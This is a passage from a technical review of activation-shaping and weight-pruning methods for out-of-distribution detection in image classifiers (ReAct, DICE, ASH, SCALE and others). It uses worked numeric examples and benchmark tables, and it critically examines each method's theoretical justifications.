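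| Activations | μ | σ | ε | Average before cap | Removed by cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.042 |
| OOD, same centre | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.82 | 0.137 |
| OOD, lower centre | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.39 | 0.034 |
| OOD, lower centre, wider spread | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.47 | 0.067 |

When ID and OOD activations have the same centre, the cap removes about three times as much from the OOD activations, as the argument requires. However, the OOD activations then have a higher average and therefore a larger L1 norm, which contradicts the usual finding that OOD norms are smaller. Lowering the OOD centre to zero makes the OOD norm smaller, but the cap then removes slightly less from OOD activations than from ID ones. If the OOD spread is also somewhat wider, the cap again removes more from OOD activations, and their average stays lower. The model can therefore fit both findings,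 but only if the OOD tail is heavy enough to make up for the lower centre. The proof does not establish this, so it has to be measured.

The second step goes from activations to logits. If the cap removes δ more from every unit on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, the logit of a class falls by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights, which is a reduction only if the sum is positive. Sun and colleagues note that adding a constant t to every weight can guarantee this without changing the softmax probabilities. But this also raises the energy score by t times the L1 norm of the features, so the modified detector is partly a norm detector. Their main experiments did not use this adjustment, although they report that it also improved detection.

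Capping can raise a logit for a single image. If a unit has an activation of 5 and a weight of −0.5, a cap of 1 changes its contribution from −2.5 to −0.5. Detection depends on how individual images rank, but the proof concerns averages under the assumed distributions.

### Extreme activations in a short feature vector

A feature vector can have a few extreme activations and still have a small norm, because the norm also depends on all the weakly activated units. For example, suppose a class gives the first of eight units a weight of 2 and each of the others 0.4. An ID input activates every unit at 1. An OOD input activates the first unit at 2.5 and the rest at 0.2.

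| Input | Largest activation | L1 norm | L2 norm | Logit | Logit with cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| OOD | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The OOD input has a smaller feature vector than the ID input by either norm, but its logit is higher because its one extreme activation falls on a unit with a large weight. The cap brings the OOD logit below the ID logit and leaves the ID input unchanged. A detector based on the feature norm would rank these two inputs correctly without the cap.

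Real activations seem to follow this pattern. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked which change to an activation would best widen the gap between the ID and OOD averages without altering ID activations too much. Their objective penalises the squared change on ID data and rewards the gap, with a constant λ setting the balance. Minimising it separately at each activation value a gives

g(a) = a + λ(1 − p_out(a) / p_in(a)),

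where p_in(a) and p_out(a) are the densities of that value on ID and OOD data. If a value is twice as common on OOD inputs, the best change lowers it by λ. If it is half as common, the best change raises it by λ/2.

When Xu and colleagues estimated these densities for ImageNet and three OOD datasets, the formula lowered activations at both ends of the range and raised those in the middle. OOD inputs therefore had an excess of both very small and very large activations. The small ones help explain why the feature vectors are short, and the large ones explain why ReAct works.

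The VRA detector imitates this curve by setting small activations to zero, as ASH does, and capping large ones. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, VRA averaged an FPR95 of 25.5%, compared with 31.4% for ReAct. Most of the gain came from textures, where the FPR95 fell from 47.3% to 21.5%, while both sets of scene photographs became slightly harder to detect. The formula is optimal only for the gap between averages, and a different network may have different densities. Guglielmo and Masana trace the inconsistent performance of activation editing to differences in activation distributions.

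### Choosing which weights to remove

Capping does nothing about the many small contributions in the opening example. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, remove weights instead. They define the contribution of unit j to class k as

vₖⱼ = wₖⱼ × (average of aⱼ over the ID training images),

where wₖⱼ is the weight from the unit to the class. DICE, short for directed sparsification, keeps the largest contributions in the whole matrix and multiplies all other weights by zero. The sparsity level p is the share of weights removed. With p = 0.7 on ImageNet, DICE keeps about 614,000 of the 2.05 million weights in the final layer of a ResNet-50. The energy score then uses the masked logits.

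Here is a small example for one class, with half the weights removed.

| Unit | Weight | Average ID activation | Contribution | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | No |

An ID image of this class with activations (4, 2, 0, 0) has a logit of 5 before and after masking. Masking lowers the logit of an OOD image with activations (1, 1, 6, 0) from 2.7 to 1.5, and raises the logit of another with (1, 1, 0, 4) from −0.5 to 1.5. The average OOD logit rises from 1.1 to 1.5, but the highest OOD logit falls further below the ID logit.

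### How DICE reduces the spread of OOD logits

Sun and Li explain the improvement through variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Ignoring the constant bias, a logit is the sum of the unit contributions to one image, v₁ + v₂ + … + v_m. Its variance is

Var(v₁) + … + Var(v_m) + 2 × (the sum of Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of units).

The covariance of two contributions is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Removing units from the sum removes their variances and every covariance that involves at least one of them. If the contributions are uncorrelated, all the covariances are zero, so removing units can only lower the variance of the sum.

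Correlation can strengthen this effect or reverse it. Take two contributions, each with a variance of 1, and remove the second.

| Covariance | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the two contributions had been cancelling each other out. Redundant units can do this if their weights have opposite signs. For example, two units with identical activations and weights of 1 and −1 always add zero in total, but if the second is removed, the logit varies with the first. So pruning won't necessarily steady the logits, even when features are redundant.

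Sun and Li checked the covariances for one class of a CIFAR-10 network, using images of house numbers as the OOD data. Most were close to zero, which they take as a sign that the units are largely independent. But a network with hundreds of units has tens of thousands of pairs, so the small values add up. The covariance terms among the kept units alone came to 2.2. The variance still fell by 6.8 − 2.2 = 4.6, so the argument held in this case, but this was measured and doesn't follow from the units being independent.

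Lower variance helps only if the gap between ID and OOD logits does not shrink as fast as the standard deviation. Suppose both groups are normally distributed, with means of 10 and 5. Reducing both standard deviations from 3 to 2 raises the AUROC from 88% to 96%. Halving every logit instead halves both the standard deviations and the gap, so the AUROC of the largest logit stays the same. Sun and Li's proof does not cover the gap, so they measured it. On CIFAR-100, the average difference between the largest ID and OOD logits was 6.7 without pruning and between 7.3 and 8.0 at sparsity levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Together, the proof and this measurement make a reasonable case for the mechanism, although the proof concerns one class at a time and the energy score combines all of them.

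### What DICE gains, and which weights matter

The original tests of DICE used a DenseNet-101, another convolutional network, for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. As with ReAct, the sparsity level was chosen using a test on random noise images.

| ID dataset | Sparsity p | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, DICE | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 26.6% | 20.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
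| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 68.5% | 49.7% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.7 | 58.4% | 34.8% | 86.2% | 90.8% |

On ImageNet, DICE had a higher FPR95 than ReAct, which reached 31.4%, but combining the two lowered it to 27.3%, so they seem to correct partly different errors. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li report that DICE beat ReAct by 12.6 points. ReAct's average is 62.3% in their summary, but their figures for the individual datasets average 65.9%, so the lead should be about 16 points. On CIFAR-10, DICE made detection worse for photographs of places, raising the FPR95 from 39.4% to 48.6%.

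Masking the weights reduced accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.5% to 94.4%, and somewhat more on ImageNet, from 75.2% to 73.8%. As with ReAct, a system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original weights.

Sparsity alone does not explain the gains, because the choice of weights matters more than how many are left. In a comparison on ImageNet, Sun and Li removed 70% of the weights or units in several ways. Removing weights at random raised the FPR95 to 76.3%, and removing the units with the smallest weight vectors raised it to 90.8%. Removing the weights closest to zero, a standard way of compressing networks, lowered it only to 52.8%.

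Results at different sparsity levels suggest that much of DICE's benefit comes from discarding units that count strongly against a class, rather than units that are irrelevant to it. Activations in these networks are never negative, so a contribution has the same sign as its weight, and DICE removes the most negative contributions first. On CIFAR-10, removing 10% of the weights brought the FPR95 down to 21.9%, almost as low as removing 90% did. On ImageNet, removing the first 10% reduced it from 58.4% to 40.3%, about three quarters of the best improvement. Sun and Li observe that the units with strongly negative contributions vary a lot on OOD images, while those in the middle of the ranking contribute little on either in-distribution or OOD images.

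This fits the sign-alignment account of Park and colleagues. If the units that lower a class's logit are mostly inactive on images of that class, removing them should barely affect the correct logit. On an OOD image these units may activate unpredictably, so removing them makes the logits vary less.

### Removing the most and least sensitive weights

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rank weights by how strongly they affect the energy score. For each weight, they take the absolute value of the score's gradient and average it over the training images. In the final layer, the gradient has a simple form. A small change in the weight from unit j to class k alters the logit in proportion to the activation aⱼ, and the logit affects the energy score in proportion to the class's softmax probability. The sensitivity is therefore

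Mₖⱼ = average of (probability of class k × |aⱼ|).

If a unit has an activation of 2 and the network gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B 0.1, the image adds 1.8 to the average for class A and 0.2 to that for class B. A weight has a high sensitivity if its unit is very active on images that the network assigns to the weight's class. Unlike DICE's formula, this one does not directly use the weight's value.

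The method sets to zero the weights with the lowest and highest sensitivities. It does the same with whole units, whose sensitivity is the average of Mₖⱼ over all classes. Because the probabilities add up to one, this average is the unit's mean absolute activation divided by the number of classes. In the final layer, unit pruning therefore removes the units that are least and most active on ID data.

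On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, removing weights alone gave an FPR95 of 34.0%, removing units alone gave 29.1%, and removing both gave 25.9%, with an AUROC of 94.2%. Adding ReAct lowered the FPR95 to 23.1%. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the energy score had an FPR95 of 32.1% before any removal. Removing weights alone lowered it to 24.5%, slightly better than the 25.2% from removing both weights and units.

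These figures are better than those for ReAct and DICE, but some of the difference may come from the tuning data. Chen and colleagues chose the pruning percentages using 50,000 real OOD images from a larger version of ImageNet, whereas ReAct and DICE were tuned using only random noise.

In their ablations, removing only the most sensitive 0.5% of weights already improved detection considerably. But removing sensitive weights also lowered classification accuracy. Removing the most sensitive 1% cut ID accuracy from 76.1% to 71.6%, while removing the least sensitive 40% cut it only to 75.1%. When whole units were removed instead, removing the most sensitive improved detection much more than removing the least sensitive, which helped only marginally. Discarding irrelevant units does not explain this result, because the most useful units to remove were those most active on familiar images.

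Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Removing the most sensitive weights should make the energy score change less abruptly, which other researchers have linked to better generalisation. Removing the least sensitive weights should lower OOD logits more than ID logits, because weights that matter little on ID data should matter more on OOD data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee. Their measurements do not fit the second explanation well, because pruning raised the energy scores of both ID and OOD images. Detection improved because the OOD scores ended up in a narrower range, which is closer to the variance argument for DICE than to the second explanation.

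## Is it pruning or scaling that separates the inputs?

ReAct and DICE use ID data to decide in advance what to cap or remove. ASH (activation shaping) needs no training data because it sets a new threshold for each image. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) set most of an image's activations to zero and usually change the large ones that remain. The best versions of ASH beat ReAct on ImageNet, but it was unclear whether the gain came from removing the small activations or changing the large ones.

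### Three versions of ASH

All three versions find the p-th percentile of the image's own activations and set everything below it to zero. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged. ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that they add up to the original total. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the total activation before pruning and s₂ is the total after it.

The second column of the table shows what each version does to the vector (6,2,1,1) when p is 50%. The other columns give the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over the four OOD datasets used in the original test of ReAct.

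| Version | (6,2,1,1) becomes | p on ImageNet | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | (6, 2, 1, 1) | – | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| ASH-P | (6, 2, 0, 0) | 60% | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 65% | 22.7% | 95.1% |
| ASH-S | (20.9, 7.0, 0, 0) | 90% | 22.8% | 95.1% |

Pruning alone improved detection, but changing the remaining activations improved it much more. ASH-B sets all the remaining activations to the same value while preserving the L1 norm of the original vector. Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the remaining activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, which doesn't preserve the norm. With p at 65%, the AUROC was still 90.8%, above the energy score's 86.2%. Knowing which units are most active is therefore useful even without knowing how active they are.

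ASH-S works much better when the threshold is set separately for each image. When Djurisic and colleagues used one threshold for all images, its FPR95 at p = 90% rose from 22.8% to 54.7%. A percentile keeps the same number of units for every image, but with a common threshold that number varies.

Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that large networks produce more features than the task needs, and that ASH removes the redundant part. As evidence, they report that setting 90% of activations to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.0%. But this shows only that the small activations rarely decide the predicted class. They could be uncorrelated with the large ones, and so not redundant, and still have little effect on the largest logit. The conjecture also doesn't explain why removing small activations should lower OOD scores more than ID scores. The paper ends with a "call for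 explanation" that invites other researchers to work out why the method is effective.

### SCALE keeps the multiplier and drops the pruning

Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind VRA) took up the question in 2023. Their method, SCALE, prunes nothing and multiplies the whole feature vector by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of activations above the p-th percentile).

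This is the ratio s₁/s₂ from ASH-S. Here are two vectors with the same total activation, with p at 50%.

| Feature vector | Total | Total of the top half | r | Multiplier exp(r) | Share that pruning would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1, 1) | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 20% |
| (3, 3, 2, 2) | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 40% |

SCALE enlarges the flatter vector about 1.5 times as much as the more concentrated one, while pruning takes more away from the flatter vector. If ID features are flatter than OOD features, scaling should therefore help detection and pruning should hurt it.

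Doubling every activation leaves r unchanged, so r depends only on how evenly the activation is spread across units, not on its total. When no activation is negative, r is 1 if only the top units are active and approaches 1/(1 − p) if all units are equally active. At p = 85%, the setting Xu and colleagues use on ImageNet, the upper limit is about 6.7.

"Scaling" is a slightly misleading name for what happens here. Multiplying every image's logits by the same number would not change how the images rank by their largest logit, so any benefit has to come from the differences in r. Without biases, scaling turns the largest logit z into exp(r) × z, and the logarithm of this is

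r + log z.

The energy score also depends on the other logits, but after scaling they hardly matter. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) measured the largest logit's share of the energy score in an ImageNet ResNet-50. Scaling raised that share from an average of 97.6% to 100.0% for ID images and from 92.3% to 99.9% for OOD images. SCALE therefore ranks images almost exactly by the sum of two scores, one for flatness and one for the largest logit. In *AdaSCALE*, Regmi (2025) similarly describes the method as combining two signals that can make up for each other's failures.

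This also helps explain why the FPR95 of ASH-S rose from 22.8% to 36.7% when Djurisic and colleagues multiplied by r instead of exp(r). Multiplying by r adds log r, rather than r, to the log of the logit, and log r varies less. Between the two vectors in the table, r differs by 0.42 but log r by only 0.29, so flatness has less effect.

### The condition for scaling to help

Xu and colleagues derive a condition under which ID features are flatter. They extend Sun and colleagues' model of ID activations, a bell curve with negative values set to zero (a rectified Gaussian), to OOD activations as well. The two groups have different values of the curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their proposition is that if

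μ/σ for ID inputs > μ/σ for OOD inputs,

then for some range of percentiles the top activations hold a smaller share of the total on ID inputs than on OOD inputs. The ID inputs then have the larger r.

Writing γ for μ/σ, the expected share of the top activations in this model is

(1 − p)(γ + C) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)),

where φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve and the area to its left. C is the average of a standard Gaussian variable above its p-th percentile, which is 1.55 for p = 85%.

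| μ/σ | Share held by the top 15% | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 35% | 2.8 |

The published proof relies on rough approximations. One replaces 1/(1 + C/γ) with 1 − C/γ, which changes 0.39 to −0.55 for γ = 1 and p = 85%. The result can be derived without them, because differentiating the formula above shows that, within the model, the share falls as μ/σ rises whenever the percentile threshold is above zero. Whether real activations fit the model and meet this condition remains an open question.

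The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is modest. Xu and colleagues applied a chi-square test and took average p-values above 0.05 as confirmation. If the assumption were exactly right, the p-values would average about 0.5, but the averages ranged from 0.08 for iNaturalist to 0.30 for ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the measured activations met the condition, and r was clearly larger for ID images. The AUROC of scaling alone rose with the percentile up to 85%, while the AUROC of pruning alone fell steadily. The next table gives the OpenOOD results for a ResNet-50.

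| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% | 76.2% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| ASH-S | 79.6% | 96.5% | 75.5% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 76.2% |

These results show that scaling accounts for most of ASH's success, but they are weaker evidence that pruning is harmful. SCALE beat ASH-S by 1.7 points on near-OOD images, but the two were nearly equal on far-OOD images, and ASH-S was slightly better on textures. Djurisic and colleagues had also found that pruning alone improved detection on ImageNet, which conflicts with the steady decline that Xu and colleagues report. SCALE's advantage is more certain in classification, because multiplying all activations by the same positive number preserves the order of the logits, apart from any effect of the biases.

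Djurisic, ASH's first author, also gave up pruning. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) multiplies the logits by the square of s₁/s₂ and leaves the activations unchanged. It justifies this with ReAct's finding that OOD inputs produce abnormally high activations, rather than with redundancy.

### Using the same ratio in training

Xu and colleagues also built a training method, Intermediate Tensor Shaping (ISH), on the assumption that a large r marks a training image as typical of the ID data. ISH starts from a trained network and continues training it for ten epochs, or passes through the data. For one image, the usual gradient for the weight from unit j to class k is

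(predicted probability of class k − target) × aⱼ,

where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. ISH multiplies aⱼ by exp(r) in this formula only, so the network's output for a given image does not change. With the same prediction error and the same aⱼ, an image with r = 1.67 moves the weight 1.5 times as far as an image with r = 1.25.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, scored with SCALE | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
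|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.4% | 96.5% | 76.1% |
| Ten more ordinary epochs | 82.7% | 96.2% | 76.8% |
| Ten epochs of ISH | 84.0% | 96.8% | 76.7% |

About half of the near-OOD improvement came from the extra training itself. The remaining 1.3 points may not all be due to the reweighting, because Xu and colleagues also lowered the weight decay for ISH and found that doing so improved detection. Giving more weight to images with a small r, or to images chosen at random, would test more directly whether r identifies the right images, but the table includes no such experiment.

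### Three of four benchmarks violate the condition

In April 2026, Guglielmo and Masana checked SCALE's condition on the four main OpenOOD set-ups and found that it failed in three. Judging by their activation profiles, these were probably CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, all with a ResNet-18, where the top activations were weaker on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. The top activations were stronger on OOD inputs only for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the case Xu and colleagues had analysed.

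The network may matter more than the dataset here, as Guglielmo and Masana suggest. ImageNet-200's classes are a subset of ImageNet's, and both datasets share the same five OOD test sets, yet their profiles point in opposite directions.

When the condition fails, the top units hold a larger share of the activation on ID inputs than on OOD inputs. Pruning then removes proportionally more activation from OOD inputs, and scaling enlarges their activations more. Guglielmo and Masana confirmed that the top units' share was larger on ID inputs at most percentiles, and concluded that pruning separates the inputs better at those percentiles, but their detection results only partly fit this conclusion.

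| Set-up | Condition | Energy score | ASH-P (prune) | ASH-S (prune and scale) | SCALE (scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fails | 90.0% | 89.5% | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fails | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | Fails | 87.5% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Holds | 84.0% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 90.4% |

All figures are AUROCs. Scaling made detection much worse on CIFAR-10, as the reversed condition predicts. But it helped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, even though the condition failed there too. Pruning alone never changed the result by more than 1.4 points, and it helped most on ImageNet, where it should have done harm. ASH-S and SCALE rank in the predicted order on the last three rows, by small margins, and in the wrong order on CIFAR-10.

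The condition is thus a rough guide at best. Like the proof for ReAct, it concerns averages, not individual images. The shares may also differ very little at the percentile a method uses, and Guglielmo and Masana point out that the choice between pruning and scaling then hardly matters.

Results on CIFAR-10 also depend on the network. With a DenseNet-101 and an older set of OOD datasets, Xu and colleagues found that SCALE raised the AUROC from 94.6% to 97.3%. With a ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC from 89.6% to 86.2%, which agrees with the 2026 test.

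Regmi's AdaSCALE adjusts the percentile for each input. It slightly alters an image and measures how much the highest activations change, because Regmi found that they change more on OOD images. If they change a lot, the method counts more units as "top" units, which lowers r. For (3,3,2,2), counting three units instead of two reduces r from 1.67 to 1.25. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, the better of two versions reached 91.6% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, against SCALE's 90.4%. On CIFAR-10, where the flatness score tends to be higher for OOD images, the added signal did not make up for this error. The two versions reached 86.7% and 77.8%, both below the energy score's 90.0%.

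### Why negative activations break the ratio

The ratio r measures flatness only if no activation is negative. Otherwise, positive and negative activations cancel in the total, and r can fall below 1 or even zero. The table compares r with the same ratio computed from absolute values, again with p at 50%.

| Feature vector | Total | Top half by value | r | r from absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
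| (5, 1, −2, −3) | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 11/8 = 1.38 |
| (5, 1, −1, −2) | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 9/7 = 1.29 |

By absolute value, the first vector is flatter, but r is larger for the second. SCALE would therefore enlarge the wrong one.

On two networks with negative activations, the transformers ViT and Swin, Kim and colleagues found that r no longer separated ID from OOD images and was sometimes larger for OOD images. Computing r from absolute values fixed much of the problem. On ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, SCALE had an average AUROC of 68.3%, below the energy score's 72.1%. Setting negative activations to zero when computing r raised SCALE's AUROC to 78.7%, and using absolute values raised it to 81.6%, so the negative activations evidently contain useful information about how the activation is spread. Using absolute values did not help on the transformer DeiT3-B, where the AUROC stayed at 80.5%.

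### Are ID activations more or less concentrated?

Whether scaling by r should help depends on whether ID or OOD activation is more concentrated, and researchers make opposite assumptions about this. ReAct and SCALE are both consistent with the view that OOD inputs strongly activate a few units. *DAVIS* assumes that OOD inputs produce "weaker, more uniform activations".

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Park and colleagues counted active units and found fewer for ID images, but this count does not show whether activation is more concentrated for ID or OOD images.

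| Input | Feature vector | L1 norm | Active units | Share of the largest unit | r at p = 75% | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (3, 3, 3, 0) | 9 | 3 | 33% | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| OOD | (6, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 4 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.56 |

The ID vector has fewer active units, but the OOD vector is more concentrated. The negative-aware norm would rank the ID input higher here because it divides by the number of active units and so favors sparse vectors. SCALE would also rank it higher, but because it favors flatter vectors.

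Which of two activation vectors is more concentrated can depend on the percentile. The largest unit of (5,2,2,1) holds 50% of the total activation, against 40% for (4,4,1,1), but the two largest units hold 70%, against 80%. Calling one group of inputs "more concentrated" is therefore incomplete without the share of units over which concentration is measured.

Whether ID or OOD inputs produce more concentrated activation differs between networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Guglielmo and Masana found that OOD inputs had weaker top activations and stronger low-ranked ones than ID inputs. ID activation is therefore more concentrated in that network, which matches DAVIS's assumption and is compatible with the count of active units. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found the reverse, with OOD activation more concentrated. Kim and colleagues found the same excess of extreme OOD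 values, on both sides of zero, in several ImageNet networks with negative activations.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that language models' representations become more concentrated when inputs are less familiar, though it did not test OOD detection. It measured how much of the squared length of a model's last hidden state, the vector used to predict the next word, comes from its largest 10% of entries. This share increased with the difficulty of mathematics problems, the number of wrong answer options and the length of the text. It also increased when the text contradicted what the model had learned. The trend was clear across datasets but noisy for individual inputs, which a detector has to judge one at a time.

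Jin and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch. Its hidden states became more concentrated early in training, then spread out again as it learned the training patterns, but its hidden states for unfamiliar combinations remained more concentrated. If image classifiers go through similar phases, the direction of the difference might depend on how far training has progressed, which could be one reason it varies between networks. Nobody has tested this explanation on the OpenOOD networks.

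### Giving every input the same activation profile

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift, doesn't require knowing the direction. Before use, it sorts each ID training image's activations from largest to smallest, then averages the values at each rank across images. For example, two images with sorted activations (6, 2, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 2, 0) give the reference profile (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5).

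At test time, the method replaces an image's largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest value, and so on. With the profile (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5), for example, the activations (0, 9, 1, 2) become (0.5, 5, 1.5, 3). The network then computes the logits and the energy score as usual. Unlike ASH and SCALE, the method has no percentile to tune, and it works with negative activations.

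After this step, every image has the same L1 norm, L2 norm and sparsity, by any measure that ignores the order of the units, so none of these can contribute to the score any longer. The only information left is how the units rank, and a class's logit is highest when this ranking matches that of the class's weights. ASH's random-value test had already suggested that such information is useful.

The AUROC rose from 90.0% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, from 80.2% to 82.1% on CIFAR-100, from 87.5% to 89.5% on ImageNet-200 and from 84.0% to 86.6% on ImageNet. SCALE did better on ImageNet-200 (90.3%) and ImageNet (90.4%). Discarding norm and sparsity thus avoids SCALE's failure on CIFAR-10 but loses a useful signal elsewhere. Guglielmo and Masana also tested the method on several other architectures, where it worked more reliably than SCALE.

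To test which changes matter, one version of the method only lowers activations above the profile, and another only raises those below it. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points. The totals differ slightly from those implied by the main results.

| ID dataset | Only raising | Only lowering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
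| ImageNet-200 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet | +2.2 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Lowering high activations resembles ReAct, so its benefit is unsurprising. The benefit from raising activations is harder to explain if editing improves detection by suppressing excessive OOD activity. On CIFAR-10, however, raising activations alone helped very little, and combining the two changes cancelled most of the gain from lowering them. With both changes, the AUROC for house numbers fell by 3.0 points.

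Detection improves mainly because the scores vary less. On ImageNet, the full method reduced the gap between the average ID and OOD energy scores from 4.9 to 4.4, which by itself would make detection harder. But the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for the ID scores and from 2.5 to 1.9 for the OOD scores, so the two groups overlapped less. Sun and Li give a similar explanation for DICE.

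## Can a network learn sparse features that improve detection?

ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE are applied to a trained network, so they depend on the features it has already learned. Other researchers have tried to produce sparsity through training, but they use the word in different senses. Some add a loss term that encourages sparse features. Others train a classifier in which most weights are zero, which does not necessarily make its features sparse. The most recent studies keep the classifier unchanged and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the classifier's features into a code in which most entries are zero. The success or failure of one approach is weak evidence about the others.

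### A loss that rewards sparsity

In *Improving Energy-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Sparsity Regularization*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to produce highly sparse representations of ID images. They aimed to widen the difference between the network's outputs for ID and OOD images, so that the energy score separates the two better. Their loss has no settings to tune, unlike the training method they wanted to improve.

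That older method comes from Liu and colleagues, who also fine-tuned networks with outliers, meaning images from outside the training classes that the network sees during training. In terms of the energy score S, the extra loss in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, part of a software library for OOD detection, is

α × max(0, s_in − S)² for an ID image, and
α × max(0, S − s_out)² for an outlier.

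An ID image adds nothing to this loss once its score reaches s_in, and an outlier adds nothing once its score falls to s_out. If s_in is 20 and s_out is 8, an ID image that scores 17 adds 9α and an outlier that scores 10 adds 4α. The two thresholds need to be tuned for each dataset.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues combined their sparsity loss with outlier training and called the result Sparsity-Regularized Outlier Exposure. They also replaced the usual 230-gigabyte outlier collection with a 40-megabyte one. They report that the sparsity loss is effective and that the combined detector beat the leading methods of the time by a large margin.

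The combined detector's lead is weak evidence for sparsity, because training with outliers can greatly improve detection on its own. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with outliers cut the energy score's average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3% without any sparsity term, according to ecosyste.ms' *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection (Energy OOD)*, a copy of the page for Liu and colleagues' code. Isolating the effect of sparsity requires comparing four networks: one with neither the sparsity term nor outlier training, one with each alone, and one with both.

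Even then, the norm of the features could confound the comparison, because whether a sparser vector has a higher energy score depends on which norm is held fixed. A sparsity loss that also changes the norm could therefore raise or lower the score. Controlling the norm may also affect sparsity. The T2FNorm paper reports that its training method, which normalises features, makes them sparser.

### Training each class on a few units

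*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) builds sparsity into how the network computes its logits. In its method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), the logit of a class is the sum of only its s largest contributions, where a contribution is a weight times an activation. The following example uses the activations (3, 2, 1, 2) and s = 2.

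| Class | Weights | Contributions | Ordinary logit | SNN logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5, −1, 0.2) | (3, 1, −1, 0.4) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.8, 1, 0.6) | (−1.5, 1.6, 1, 1.2) | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Class A uses units 1 and 2, and class B uses units 2 and 4. The selection can change from one image to the next. Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss to these logits, so within the final layer it updates only the weights of the selected units. Sun and Li's DICE also keeps the largest contributions, but it selects them after training, when the features can no longer adapt.

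The selection rule removes negative contributions before positive ones. In the example, both classes lose the unit that counts against them. In a real network with many units, a class's logit may keep little or none of the evidence against that class. Much of DICE's benefit seemed to come from discarding negative contributions, so some of SNN's success may come from the signs of the contributions it removes as well as their number.

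For detection, SNN divides the feature vector by its L2 norm and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image. This distance uses every unit, including those that the predicted class does not use. The restriction therefore affects detection only by changing the features that the network learns.

### Why might fewer features make distances more useful?

In a space with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest of a set of random points tend to be almost equally far from a given point. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate the problem with 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube. A smaller cube that contains ten of them on average has 0.02% of the volume. In two dimensions, its sides are 1.4% as long as those of the large cube. In 2,048 dimensions, they are 99.6% as long, so a neighbourhood of ten points covers nearly the full range of every feature.

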